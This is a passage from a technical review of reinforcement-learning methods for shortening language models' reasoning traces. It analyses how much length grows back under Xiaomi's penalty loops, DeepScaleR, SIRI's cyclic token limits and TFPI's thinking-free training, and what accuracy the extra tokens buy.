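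Li and colleagues blame the optimizer, the part of the training program that updates the model's weights. Each batch yields a gradient, the direction in which a small change in the weights would most improve the training objective. Their optimizer, AdamW, follows a running average of recent gradients, so the first updates of the accuracy phase still include gradients from the compression phase.

This can explain the first few steps, but 25 steps is a long time for the effect to last. With AdamW's usual setting, each step keeps 90% of the old average and adds 10% of the new gradient. Li and colleagues don't give their setting, but with this one the old gradients have 21% of the weight in the average after 15 steps and 7% after 25. They could still cancel out the new gradients if they were much larger. If they were ten times larger, for example, the two would balance after about 23 steps. Such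 a large difference is possible, because compression changed length far faster than accuracy training did. Selection of longer correct rollouts would also start slowly, but length would then stay flat at first rather than fall. Clearing the running average at the switch would show whether the old gradients cause the delay, but Li and colleagues report no such run.

The delay can mislead anyone who measures regrowth. An experimenter who removed the penalty from this model and stopped 20 steps later would have concluded that traces stay short. The delay also suggests that the 81% figure for MiMo-7B-RL is too low. If Li and colleagues measured the 16% cut at the end of compression, the traces must have shortened further before they grew. The scale of their plot goes down to 76%, and a return from there to 97% would mean that the model lost 88% of its saving. The 52% figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B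 may be too low for the same reason.

### What grew back and what stayed short

Compression changed the models' writing style as well as its length. Qwen3-30B-A3B began writing fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" instead of sentences, and mixed formulas into them. During the accuracy phases, it mostly returned to ordinary sentences. This happened in both loops. Some of the regrowth therefore comes from restored grammar, which uses tokens but may add little to the reasoning.

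Li and colleagues also counted the word "but", which often introduces a doubt or a second attempt in a reasoning trace. Both its count and its share of all tokens fell during compression and rose again during accuracy training. The share ranged from roughly 2.0% to 2.6%, so trace length alone doesn't explain the change. Regrowth therefore didn't just restore the grammar that compression had removed. The regrown traces also seem to have contained more changes of direction, although a word count can't show whether those led to more correct answers.

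In both models, the minimum response length on the validation problems fell sharply during compression and stayed low through the accuracy phases that followed. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a more efficient way to solve easy problems. The longest responses, often on problems that the models never solved, reached the token limit throughout training.

This pattern is to be expected, because the advantages on mastered problems are zero. The outcome reward does nothing to lengthen those responses again, while on problems with mixed results, longer rollouts can become more common if they are correct more often. But the minimum length is weak evidence for this pattern, because it depends on a single response. If most responses to easy problems had grown by half and one had stayed short, the minimum would be the same. Average length on the easiest quarter of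 the problems would be a much better measure.

The average length also doesn't show whether many responses grew a little or a few ran to the context limit. Li and colleagues set that limit to 64,000 tokens in their main experiment. If the loops used the same limit, each extra 1% of responses that reached it instead of stopping at about 20,000 tokens would have raised the average by around 440 tokens. Two extra percentage points of such responses would account for almost 4 of the 11 points that Qwen3-30B-A3B regained in its first loop.

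### What could have caused the regrowth

The division by response length in ordinary GRPO cannot have caused this regrowth, because Li and colleagues trained both models in these loops with Dr. GRPO, which omits that division. The division may still add to regrowth elsewhere.

Selection is a better candidate. Accuracy and length rose together in the later part of the accuracy phases, as they should if longer traces were spreading because they were correct more often. But training on correct answers tends to raise accuracy anyway, so the two could have risen for separate reasons. The small accuracy loss from compression also weakens this explanation. The first compression of Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered accuracy by less than one point. If traces at 79% of the original length work nearly as well, long rollouts can't have much of an advantage on average, yet the model regained half of the length it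 had lost. Long rollouts could still have an advantage on hard problems that is offset by a disadvantage on easy ones. Comparing long and short rollouts for the same problem, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether this happened, but Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

They say that compression followed by recovery was consistent across models and algorithms, including DAPO, but their DAPO experiment included only compression. Every loop they describe used Dr. GRPO, with an addition for Qwen3-30B-A3B that stabilizes training for its architecture. They describe one run for each of the two models, so it's unclear whether the gap between 52% and 81% reflects the models, the number of steps or chance.

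### Collapse when compression runs too long

To see what happens when no accuracy phase interrupts compression, Li and colleagues continuously compressed MiMo-7B-SFT, an earlier version of the Xiaomi model. They tried batches in which 10%, 20%, 40% or 90% of the problems were already mastered. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly at first, then collapsed at every setting, sooner when more problems were mastered. The collapsed model gave wrong final answers with no reasoning before them, rather than gibberish.

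They explain this as a loophole in the reward. A problem that the model fails carries no length penalty, so the model could supposedly do better by failing quickly than by solving the problem at length. Their formula contradicts this, at least for a single response, because a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one never earns less than 0. A failure can raise the group's total reward. In the invented example, the eight correct rollouts earn a total of 5.83 points. If one of them had been wrong, the penalty would have vanished and the other seven would have earned 7. But the algorithm compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so the wrong one would have had the lowest score and the update would have made it less likely.

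Another part of their account seems more plausible. The model's shorter reasoning spreads from mastered problems to harder ones, which it then begins to fail. Once it fails every rollout for a problem, all the advantages are zero, so training no longer corrects the failure. The falling median still favors shorter traces on problems the model can solve. This would also explain why a larger proportion of mastered problems made the collapse happen sooner. Their experiments don't show which of the two explanations is right.

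Developers can avoid the collapse by stopping early. Li and colleagues watch validation accuracy and response length, and stop where accuracy first shows a sustained decline while length is still falling. Because it takes time to see that a decline is sustained, this means saving checkpoints and going back to an earlier one. Stopping after a fixed number of steps would work poorly because the safe number varies between runs. MiMo-7B-RL lost 2.7 points over 385 steps of compression, while MiMo-7B-SFT, with the same 10% of mastered problems but a different algorithm, collapsed within about 250.

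*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) also found that length penalties can wreck a model, but it recommends hard limits instead. Training with an explicit length penalty collapsed even when accuracy had five times the weight of length, while training with a fixed token budget shared between several problems remained stable. Li and colleagues concluded that compression has to be soft, because cutting mastered responses off at the target length led to exploding gradients, slightly longer responses and stretches of meaningless repetition. Neither conclusion holds in general. Hou and colleagues shortened traces by nearly two thirds with hard limits, and Li and colleagues' own penalty was stable for as long as they needed it. The details of each method probably matter more than whether it uses a hard limit or a soft penalty.

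No one followed the deeper cuts with an accuracy phase. In the loops, Li and colleagues stopped compressing after 10 to 20 steps, when the traces had lost around a fifth of their length. If selection drives regrowth, traces should regrow faster in a model that has lost 37.5% of its trace length and 2.7 points of accuracy than in one that has lost 21% of its trace length and almost no accuracy, but this can't be confirmed from their data.

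One compressed checkpoint, trained only on mathematics problems, also gave responses 22% to 35% shorter on tests of code, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and logic puzzles. Its accuracy on the code test rose by 3.7 points because about 18% of the responses that had previously been cut off for length now fit within the limit. It is also unknown whether these responses would grow back during an accuracy phase on mathematics. Xiaomi's researchers also compressed a tool-using agent and cut the tokens it used on software tasks by 67%, but no accuracy phase followed there either.

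### The missing control, and a run that has one

Li and colleagues show no uncompressed control, so the final 97% could represent a large saving or none. They claim that their loops surpass the accuracy ceiling of continuous training with the outcome reward, but they don't plot a continuous run for comparison. The plot for Qwen3-30B-A3B starts at step 150, so even the trend before compression is missing.

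It could be either, because length moves in different directions under similar training. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO with no length penalty slowly shortened a model's responses, which levelled off at about 5,500 tokens. If the traces of an uncompressed Qwen3-30B-A3B had become 10% shorter over the same 450 steps, they would have ended up shorter than those of the model that went through two rounds of compression.

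Length instead rose in an experiment by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), reported in *Beyond the Verdict*. They trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model, to judge programming-contest programs and, if a program is faulty, to produce an input that breaks it. The model can run code while it works. They continued training from one checkpoint in two ways, once with a length penalty that they switched on and off, and once with no penalty, so the second run serves as the control that Xiaomi's experiment lacks. Without a penalty, median length rose from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens in 50 steps. If Qwen3-30B-A3B's length would also have grown by 31% without a penalty, it would have reached about 31,000 tokens, and the 23,100 it actually ended with would be a considerable saving.

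Arbiter's growth in length barely improved its results. In the run without a penalty, the proportion of faulty programs it broke rose from 59.8% to 60.9% over 100 steps, while its accuracy at telling good programs from faulty ones fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. Timeouts explain much of this. The model wrongly accepted fewer faulty programs, which gave it more chances to break one, but it ran out of time on far more of them. Deng and colleagues excluded timed-out attempts from the weight updates, so training never penalized an attempt for being too slow. Longer attempts could therefore become more common through the success of those that finished.

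Deng and colleagues' penalty resembles Xiaomi's but applies under less strict conditions. It takes 0.6 off the reward of a successful rollout that is longer than three quarters of the best-scoring rollouts in its group, provided that at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. They turned it on for 20 steps at a time, whenever the reward stopped improving, and left it off for 50 steps in between. The run with these penalty phases had shorter responses and fewer timeouts than the control, and it avoided the control's late drop in reward. They don't report length at the end of each phase, so the share of the length reduction that was lost can't be calculated.

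Deng and colleagues also tried leaving the penalty on. Median length fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, where the model broke 62.3% of faulty programs, and then to 12,900, where it broke 59.1% and used fewer rounds of interaction with its tools. They therefore alternate phases with and without the penalty, so that the model has room for longer attempts when those are useful. They intend some regrowth, which the next penalty phase limits. Other researchers run similar cycles by tightening and loosening a token limit.

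*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi has since trained newer models in one large reinforcement learning run instead of alternating phases. A grader compares the solutions to each task and steers the model towards shorter ones as well as correct ones. Because this run encourages brevity and accuracy together, no separate accuracy phase has to follow it.

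## Raising the token limit: DeepScaleR and SIRI

Developers who shorten traces with a token limit often raise the limit again later in training. Unlike in Xiaomi's accuracy phases, some pressure on length remains, because a response that runs past the new limit still gets no reward, but traces grow back anyway. In the best-measured case, a training method called SIRI, two models regained between 56% and 94% of the length they had lost on four mathematics tests as the limit rose from about 8,000 tokens back to 16,000.

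### DeepScaleR's three limits

SIRI builds on DeepScaleR, which Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley released in February 2025. They trained the 1.5B model on about 40,000 mathematics problems with GRPO and an outcome reward, raising the token limit from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000. They started low to save money. They estimated that copying DeepSeek-R1's training with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens would have taken 70,000 GPU hours, even for a model this small, whereas their staged run took 3,800.

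The first limit was tight. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, went through DeepScaleR's training logs and found that it cut off about 42% of responses at the start. That probably explains why accuracy on AIME24 began at 22.9%, when the same model scored 28.8% in the ordinary evaluation. Accuracy reached 33% by step 1,040, when the limit rose to 16,000, then 38% by step 1,520, when it rose to 24,000, and 43% at the end. (The model card, Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, has the second stage end at 43% and the third begin at 38%. The same team's card for a later model, *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, gives 33%, 38% and 43%, which makes more sense.)

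The model card gives no lengths for the separate stages, and the public logs can be misleading. According to the notes in the *DeepScaleR* (2025) code repository, a software fault compressed the 1,600 steps of the original 8,000-token run into 400 to 500, so that log shows the wrong rate for any change in length.

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, measured the finished DeepScaleR model at 8,585 tokens on AIME24 and 3,054 on MATH500, compared with 12,333 and 4,745 for the original model. DeepScaleR therefore still wrote about a third less than the model it started from, although its token limit had tripled during training. These figures don't show how short the traces were at the end of the first stage, so they can't be used to calculate what share of the saving was later lost.

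### The same recipe on a larger model

In *Training Math Reasoning Model with Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA applied DeepScaleR's recipe to the distilled 7B model and reported response lengths during training. Under the 8,000-token limit, the average response to the training problems fell to 3,500 tokens. After 450 steps it began to rise again, although the reward had not changed, and it was about 4,000 tokens when they raised the limit to 16,000 at step 2,500. It then grew much faster, reaching 6,500 tokens in 400 steps.

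This rise in length took hundreds of steps. If the old limit had only been cutting off longer responses, the extra length would have appeared at the first step. Chen and colleagues also continued a second run under the 8,000-token limit and concluded from the comparison that the model sped up once the old limit no longer applied. The second run is an imperfect control, because they also doubled the number of rollouts per problem when they raised the limit.

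Length on the training problems then levelled off between 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, far below the limit. Chen and colleagues raised the limit again, to 24,000 tokens, and trained only on the hardest 2,200 problems. After about 350 steps, length began to fall. A higher limit seems to permit growth rather than cause it. Once few responses reach the limit, raising it further makes little difference to the reward.

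Raising the token limit improved accuracy on AIME24. The model scored 55.4% at the end of the 8,000-token stage, almost the same as before training, and then 62.2%, 65.9% and 68.0% after stages at 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000. The run that stayed at 8,000 had reached only about 57% by step 3,500. On MATH500, raising the limit made little difference: accuracy rose from 92.8% to 94.1% during the 8,000-token stage and changed by no more than 0.2 points afterwards.

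Chen and colleagues also tried starting at 16,000 tokens, without the short stage. That run reached 58.9% on AIME24, and 61% after a further stage at 24,000. Based on their average time per step, it needed about 127 hours on 128 GPUs, compared with about 116 for the two stages that reached 62.2%. So the short first stage did not reduce accuracy and may have saved a little time. The run could nearly serve as the uncompressed control needed to study regrowth, but they don't report how long its responses were.

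### SIRI's moving limit

Wen and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, took their idea from DeepScaleR's first stage, where accuracy rose while length fell sharply. They reasoned that if a short limit removes padding and a long one then lets the model explore, a developer could repeat the pair. SIRI does this by moving the limit up and down on a smooth curve. At step $t$ the limit is

$$L(t) = \frac{L_{\max} + L_{\min}}{2} + \frac{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right)$$

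with $L_{\max} = 16{,}384$, $L_{\min} = 8{,}192$ and a cycle $T$ of 640 steps. The limit starts at 16,384, passes 12,288 at step 160, reaches 8,192 at step 320 and is back at 16,384 at step 640. Wen and colleagues ran three cycles, or 1,920 steps, on the 1.5B model and on the 7B model from the same family, using DeepScaleR's training problems. The algorithm was GRPO with DAPO's looser upper clipping, and it kept the division by response length that Xiaomi's loops left out. That bias may therefore have contributed to the regrowth here.

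Trace length reached its lowest and highest points about 100 to 200 steps after the token limit did. In the first cycle, a lag of 100 steps means that traces kept getting shorter until step 420, when the limit had already risen back to about 10,000 tokens. With a lag of 200 steps, the limit would have risen to almost 13,900 tokens before traces stopped getting shorter.

Li and colleagues attributed the 25-step delay in Xiaomi's model to leftover gradients in the optimizer. These can't explain a delay of 100 steps, because at the usual setting their weight would have fallen below 0.01% by then. A simpler explanation is that length moves slowly towards a level set by the current limit, and keeps falling until that level has risen to meet it. Length would then lag the limit by up to a quarter of a cycle, or 160 steps here, which covers most of the range that Wen and colleagues observed.

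### How much length came back

The table compares the two models before training, after the third compression and after the third expansion. Wen and colleagues averaged 64 samples per question and used an evaluation limit of 16,384 tokens throughout, so a change in measurement can't explain the growth.

| Model and test set | Original tokens | Compressed | Expanded | Share of the saving lost | Accuracy, compressed to expanded |
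|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME24 | 12,333 | 7,093 | 10,049 | 56% | 40.4% → 43.6% |
| 1.5B, AIME25 | 12,264 | 6,509 | 9,739 | 56% | 29.6% → 32.2% |
| 1.5B, AMC | 8,449 | 4,700 | 7,396 | 72% | 74.6% → 75.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 4,745 | 2,881 | 4,633 | 94% | 87.7% → 88.4% |
| 7B, AIME24 | 10,306 | 6,122 | 8,585 | 59% | 56.1% → 57.1% |
| 7B, AIME25 | 11,114 | 6,386 | 9,106 | 58% | 41.5% → 45.4% |
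| 7B, AMC | 6,740 | 4,015 | 5,773 | 65% | 85.8% → 86.7% |
| 7B, MATH500 | 3,674 | 2,452 | 3,378 | 76% | 93.5% → 93.7% |

For the 1.5B model on AIME24 and MATH500 the arithmetic is

$$\frac{10{,}049 - 7{,}093}{12{,}333 - 7{,}093} \approx 56\% \qquad \frac{4{,}633 - 2{,}881}{4{,}745 - 2{,}881} \approx 94\%$$

(The abstract of *SIRI* credits the compressed 1.5B model with 46.9% fewer tokens on AIME24. That is the reduction on AIME25; on AIME24 it was 42.5%.)

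Wen and colleagues treat steps 1,600 and 1,920 as the ends of the third compression and expansion. If the models in the table come from those steps, the lag means the traces would have kept getting shorter after step 1,600 and were probably still growing at step 1,920. Both effects would make the true shares higher than those calculated here.

The evaluation limit has the opposite effect, because it cuts more from the original model's measured length than from the others'. If we use the original 1.5B model's lengths from Arora and Zanette, who allowed 32,000 tokens, and keep the SIRI models' lengths unchanged, the shares drop to 33% on AIME24 and 72% on MATH500. The true shares are probably higher, because the SIRI models, especially the expanded one, would also write somewhat more under a higher limit. Even with this correction, the share is still lower on AIME24, the harder test, than on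 MATH500.

The third compression produced almost no lasting reduction in length when compared with the previous cycle rather than the original model. Wen and colleagues say that the 1.5B model ended each cycle at nearly the same length, which implies that each later expansion added back about as much as the preceding compression had removed, much as Xiaomi's second loop did. The compressed lengths on AIME24 kept falling, from 8,065 tokens in the first cycle to 7,266 in the second and 7,093 in the third, but the last drop was only 2%.

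### Why the easier problems regrew more

SIRI's results don't fit well with the idea that longer traces spread because they are correct more often. If that is the reason, traces should regrow most where short traces lose the most accuracy. But the 1.5B model's traces grew more on MATH500, where accuracy rose by 0.7 points, than on AIME24, where it rose by 3.2 points. The increases in length were 61% and 42%.

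One reason is that the upper limit still constrained responses to hard problems. The original model averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME24 under an evaluation limit of 16,384, so many of its responses must have reached that limit. In training, such responses earned no reward even when the limit was at its highest, so full regrowth on AIME24 would have meant returning to behaviour that the reward still discouraged. The limit hardly restricted regrowth on MATH500, where responses are much shorter.

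It is also likely that length on easy problems follows length on hard ones. The limit never went below 8,192 tokens, so most responses to a MATH500-style problem would have fitted at every point in the cycle, and problems that the model always solved gave no training signal. The model must then have learned to write shorter responses, and later longer ones, mostly from harder problems, and done the same on easy ones. The 7B model's results support this reading, since its traces grew by 38% to 44% on all four test sets, whether accuracy rose by 3.9 points or 0.2. This looks more like a general change in response length than a response to what each kind of problem requires.

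Xiaomi's penalty acted directly on problems that the model had mastered, and the shortest responses to those problems stayed short after the penalty ended. A token limit of this size barely affects responses to such problems. That may be why the saving on MATH500 was lost so easily, though the evidence is weak because the two cases differ in model, algorithm and method of measurement.

### What the added tokens bought

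The 1.5B model's expansion added 2,956 tokens per AIME24 response and raised accuracy by 3.2 points, or one more correct answer for every 92,000 extra tokens. On MATH500, each additional correct answer took about 250,000 extra tokens. The 7B model needed about 246,000 on AIME24 and 463,000 on MATH500, where it gained only one correct answer in 500 problems.

Even these figures may overstate how much accuracy the longer output added, because the expansion also meant 320 more steps of training. Training can raise accuracy without longer output, as the compressed 1.5B checkpoints improved from 33.3% to 38.1% and then 40.4% on AIME24 while their traces got shorter. At the pace of the last cycle, 320 steps would have added a little over one point, so perhaps a third of the 3.2 points gained in the final expansion would have come without longer output. Before that expansion, the model had already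 gained 12.2 of its eventual 15.4 points over the original model on AIME24, and 5.3 of 6.0 on MATH500.

Song and colleagues, at Tencent, found that a higher limit can slightly lower accuracy. They also trained the 1.5B model under limits of 8,000, 16,000 and 24,000 tokens, on different portions of DeepScaleR's problems, and then tried several limits for a fourth stage. Average accuracy over five test sets was 57.5% at 16,000, 56.5% at 24,000 and 56.6% at 32,000. They continued from the 16,000 version, and a fifth stage gave 56.7% at 16,000, 55.6% at 24,000 and 53.5% at 8,000. They argue that a longer limit lets the model explore harder problems but also brings back repetitive thinking that adds nothing. The results at 16,000 and above differ by about one point and come from single runs, so they don't establish that 16,000 is the best setting, but they make it doubtful that this model had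 much to gain from a higher limit. The drop at 8,000 is larger and therefore more credible.

*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger reduction in length, with 78% fewer tokens on AIME24 and higher accuracy than the model had before training. The accuracy gain is weak evidence by itself, since almost any reinforcement learning raises the accuracy of these distilled models. Still, the result suggests that the traces from SIRI's compressed models were not close to the shortest that work.

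### Does repeated compression leave a shorter model?

Wen and colleagues compared SIRI with a model they call DAPO-DeepScaleR-16K, which they trained with the same clipping and the same problems as SIRI. They started with a limit of 8,000 tokens and raised it once, to 16,000, at step 320 for the 1.5B version and step 360 for the 7B version. Because this model also went through a stage with a short limit, the comparison shows what SIRI's later compressions add to a single compression, not how SIRI compares with a model that was never compressed.

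For the 1.5B model, they added very little. The expanded SIRI model averaged 10,049 tokens on AIME24 and the comparison model averaged 10,453, but on MATH500 SIRI's responses were longer, at 4,633 tokens versus 4,223. Averaged over the four test sets, SIRI's responses were shorter by less than 2%. SIRI was more accurate on all four, by 0.3 to 1.3 points.

The 7B results are better for SIRI. The comparison model regained almost all the length that its short stage had cut, with 9,983 tokens on AIME24 against the original model's 10,306, and 3,658 on MATH500 against 3,674. The expanded SIRI model's responses were 14% shorter than the comparison model's on AIME24 and 8% shorter on MATH500. Its accuracy was half a point lower on AIME24 and higher on the other three sets. Repeated compression can therefore leave a lasting difference, but with one run per model it is hard to say why it did so in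 one case and not the other.

The compressed SIRI models compare much better than the expanded ones. The compressed 7B model used 60% to 67% as many tokens as the comparison model, scored 1.5 points lower on AIME24, and scored higher on AIME25, AMC and MATH500. A developer who cared about cost would have done well to stop at step 1,600, before the last expansion.

The original DeepScaleR's responses are shorter than those of the 1.5B comparison model on every test set, by 1,868 tokens on AIME24 and 1,169 on MATH500, even though its limit was raised to 24,000. The highest limit used in training therefore doesn't determine how long a model's traces end up. Luo and colleagues kept the model under the 8,000 limit for 1,040 steps instead of 320, which may have made the shortening harder to undo. They also penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, a penalty that Wen and colleagues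 dropped. If each stage used its own starting checkpoint as the reference, this penalty would have kept the model close to its compressed version in the later stages and slowed the regrowth. No one has trained the versions needed to separate these possible causes.

### Rechecking and entropy

To find out what the model removed and put back, Wen and colleagues counted certain words in the 1.5B model's AIME24 responses at steps 1,280, 1,600 and 1,920. These steps were the ends of an expansion, a compression and another expansion. "Wait", which usually introduces rechecking of an earlier step, became rarer during compression and more common again during expansion. "Alternatively", "so" and "compute" hardly changed. The pattern was the same in correct and incorrect responses. Xiaomi's researchers saw the frequency of "but" rise and fall in the same way, so in both experiments the regrown text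 included a good deal of rechecking.

At steps 1,280 and 1,920, the word frequencies in correct responses were almost identical, though the later model was more accurate. Wen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model had learned to fit more information into the same space. The frequencies are consistent with that interpretation but don't establish it, because a model that made fewer mistakes and rechecked its work just as often would produce the same frequencies.

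They also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. When entropy is near zero, repeated samples for a problem are almost identical, so training has few differences to learn from. Under SIRI, entropy fell during compression and rose slowly during expansion without collapsing, and accuracy often improved while entropy was rising. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' results from training the 1.5B model under fixed limits, where entropy dropped quickly at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens but held steady at 16,000, 20,000 and 24,000.

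Entropy and length often move together in these runs, but neither seems to control the other. DAPO-DeepScaleR-16K showed a similar wave in its entropy while its limit stayed fixed at 16,000 tokens, so changes in the limit may not drive the wave. Its accuracy also rose with entropy after its length had levelled off. In DeepScaleR's logs, Song and colleagues saw entropy collapse at 24,000 tokens, the highest of the three limits, so raising the limit does not always restore entropy.

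### Cycle length and schedule shape

Wen and colleagues tried cycles of 320, 480 and 640 steps on the 1.5B model. Accuracy dropped sharply during compression with the two shorter cycles. It dropped only mildly with 640 steps, even though that schedule produced the shortest traces at its low point and the largest swings in length. The lag would explain the smaller swings in the shorter cycles. In a 320-step cycle, the limit falls for 160 steps and rises for 160, so a model that responds 100 to 200 steps late has little time to shorten its traces before the limit is high again. Short cycles would therefore produce little regrowth, mainly because there would be little compression to undo.

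SIRI also compares three schedules for the token limit, each with a 480-step cycle. The stair schedule switches abruptly between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. The cosine schedule moves smoothly between them and reaches each extreme only briefly. The third also moves smoothly but stays at each extreme for a quarter of the cycle.

The abrupt drop to 8,192 tokens hurt accuracy most, and holding the limit there for longer didn't restore it. Length and accuracy then grew most during the long stretch at 16,384. Under the cosine schedule, accuracy stayed at about 39% between steps 960 and 1,200 while traces shortened from over 9,000 tokens to around 8,000. Accuracy then fell further while the limit was slowly rising, as one would expect if the model was still adapting to the lower limits it had just passed through.

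Wen and colleagues conclude that a developer should tighten the limit gradually, as Hou and colleagues also found, and then, after raising it again, keep it high until length stops growing. They treat regrowth as part of the method and hold that ending an expansion too early loses some of the possible gain in accuracy. The amount of regrowth measured therefore depends partly on the schedule. A long stretch at the upper limit gives traces time to reach their full length, while a cosine schedule starts lowering the limit as soon as it peaks.

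## Training without the thinking section first, then with it

Xiaomi's penalty and SIRI's token limit acted directly on the reasoning trace. In *TFPI*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) shortened traces indirectly, by first training models on prompts that skip the thinking, a stage they call Thinking-Free Policy Initialization. When they then trained the 1.5B model in the ordinary way, its responses started about a third shorter than usual. Regrowth reversed less than a third of that reduction, a smaller share than in either of Xiaomi's models.

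The models in these experiments normally write a thinking section, between opening and closing markers, and then a short answer for the user. The ordinary prompt contains the problem and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and it ends where the model's turn begins. The thinking-free prompt adds an empty thinking section that is already closed, so the model goes straight to the answer. It still works through the problem there, but more briefly.

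Even without training, the empty thinking section cut the 1.5B model's average response on AIME 2025 from 16,500 tokens to 4,400 and its accuracy from 23.0% to 10.9%. Xu and colleagues next trained the model on thinking-free prompts with DAPO and an outcome reward, using 53,000 mathematics problems and token limits of 2,000, then 4,000, then 8,000. They then returned to the ordinary prompt and continued training with a limit of 16,000. For Qwen3-4B, a larger model that writes longer responses, the limits were 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 without thinking and 32,000 with it.

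### Length during the thinking-free stages

The 1.5B model's thinking-free answers shrank at first and then grew past their original length. Over four test sets they averaged 3,600 tokens before training, 1,300 after the stage with the 2,000 limit, 2,700 after the next and 4,400 after the last. The share of the saving lost is

$$\frac{4{,}400 - 1{,}300}{3{,}600 - 1{,}300} \approx 135\%$$

Accuracy in this mode rose from 8.0% to 19.7%, then 25.3%, then 28.5%. After the first stage, length and accuracy rose together, as selection should produce in a model that writes less than its best length. Some of the first-stage gain probably came from the model learning to give its answers in a form the grader accepted. On GPQA-Diamond, one of the four sets, accuracy rose from 4.2% to 32.9% while answers stayed under 1,000 tokens. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, well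 above the untrained model's score.

The thinking section got shorter too, although no training response in these stages contained one. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with both prompts after each stage. The last column gives the accuracy of a second Qwen3-4B trained with thinking under the same limits.

| Limit in the stage just finished | Tokens without thinking | Tokens with thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy if trained with thinking |
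|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4,800 | 18,600 | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 13,800 | 60.8% | 44.6% |
| 8,000 | 6,100 | 13,700 | 61.0% | 48.9% |
| 16,000 | 9,900 | 15,300 | 63.8% | 52.9% |

The token counts are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, a harder set called BeyondAIME, and GPQA-Diamond. The accuracies also cover a programming test and an instruction-following test.

When Qwen3-4B used thinking, its responses were 26% shorter after the first stage. They grew from 13,700 to 15,300 tokens in the third stage, reversing about a third of that reduction. Neither the reward nor the limit could have caused this growth directly, because every training response was still generated without thinking. Responses grew by 10% to 13% on each of the four sets, about as evenly as in SIRI's 7B model.

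Xu and colleagues also measured how often the 1.5B model rechecked its work. They split its responses at line breaks and counted the steps that contained phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The proportion of these steps fell sharply in the first stage, rose steadily in the second and rose sharply in the third. The pattern appeared both in the training responses without thinking and in the AIME 2025 responses with thinking, and the researchers conclude that checking habits learned in the answer carry over to the thinking section. On AIME 2025, the answer after the thinking section stayed between 500 and 580 tokens throughout, so almost all of the shortening in that mode was in the thinking section.

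### Length and accuracy after thinking returns

When ordinary training began, the 1.5B model's rollouts averaged about 6,000 tokens on the training problems, and the average then stayed below 7,000. A control that skipped the thinking-free stages began above 9,000, fell to around 7,500 within 300 steps and fluctuated near that level afterwards. If the original length is 9,000, the share of the saving lost was at most

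$$\frac{7{,}000 - 6{,}000}{9{,}000 - 6{,}000} \approx 33\%$$

Ordinary training lasted 472 steps, longer than any of Xiaomi's accuracy phases, so slow regrowth had time to appear.

The result is less impressive when compared with the control. The thinking-free stages gave the model a head start of more than 3,000 tokens, but the control got shorter without them, which erased at least 1,500 tokens of that. Arora and Zanette's version of the same model also got shorter under a plain outcome reward. By the end, the difference between the treated model and the control was more than 500 tokens, or about 1,500 if the treated model's average had returned to 6,000.

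These lengths come from training problems. Neither the paper nor its appendices give response lengths on the test sets after the final stage, so the 1.5B model's traces could have grown more on hard competition problems.

For Qwen3-4B, the accuracy results contain indirect evidence that long responses came back. Xu and colleagues evaluated the model with a limit of 48,000 tokens and again with 32,000. The drop in accuracy at the lower limit roughly measures how many correct answers needed more than 32,000 tokens:

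| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 points | 4.2 points | 1.9 points |
| After the thinking-free stages | 1.2 points | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| After ordinary training | 2.9 points | 5.2 points | 2.0 points |

The lower limit reduced the model's scores only slightly after the thinking-free stages, but after ordinary training it reduced them by at least as much as it had for the original model. The most likely reason is that ordinary training restored many of the very long responses. However, the two evaluations used separate samples, so a difference of a point or two could be chance, and some long attempts may have gone from wrong to right without getting longer. The lower limit reduced the scores of the control that trained with thinking from the start by 5.7 points on AIME 2025 and 4.3 on BeyondAIME, so the model that went through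 the thinking-free stages may still have depended less on very long responses than it would have without them.

Control runs don't always shorten responses. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with thinking as the control, its average response on the test sets grew from 17,100 tokens to 18,500. Thinking-free training with the same computing time shortened the average response to 14,100 tokens, 3,000 fewer than the original model's and 4,400 fewer than the control's. They did not follow it with ordinary training, so their experiment doesn't show how long the saving would last in this larger model.

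Training in both modes improved accuracy. Qwen3-4B reached 65.7% over the six test sets, compared with 62.0% for direct training with thinking given the same computing time. For the 1.5B model, the figures were 30.0% and 27.0%. Most of Qwen3-4B's gain came from the thinking-free stages, which raised its accuracy by 3.5 points in about 1,800 GPU hours. Ordinary training then added 1.9 points in another 13,500 hours.

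### Whether short limits do lasting damage

Training with thinking under the same low token limits hurt performance badly, as the last column of the first table shows. Qwen3-4B dropped from 60.3% to 44.6% in 100 steps at 4,000 tokens and recovered only to 52.9% after the stages at 8,000 and 16,000. The thinking-free version ended at 63.8%. On AIME 2025, the model trained with thinking fell from 68.3% to 36.0%, then recovered to 48.6%.

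The starting lengths explain most of the contrast. With thinking, Qwen3-4B averaged 18,600 tokens on the test sets, so a 4,000-token limit would have cut off nearly every attempt at a hard problem. Training could then reinforce only answers the model reached early. Without thinking, it averaged 4,800 tokens, and many responses already fit within the limit.

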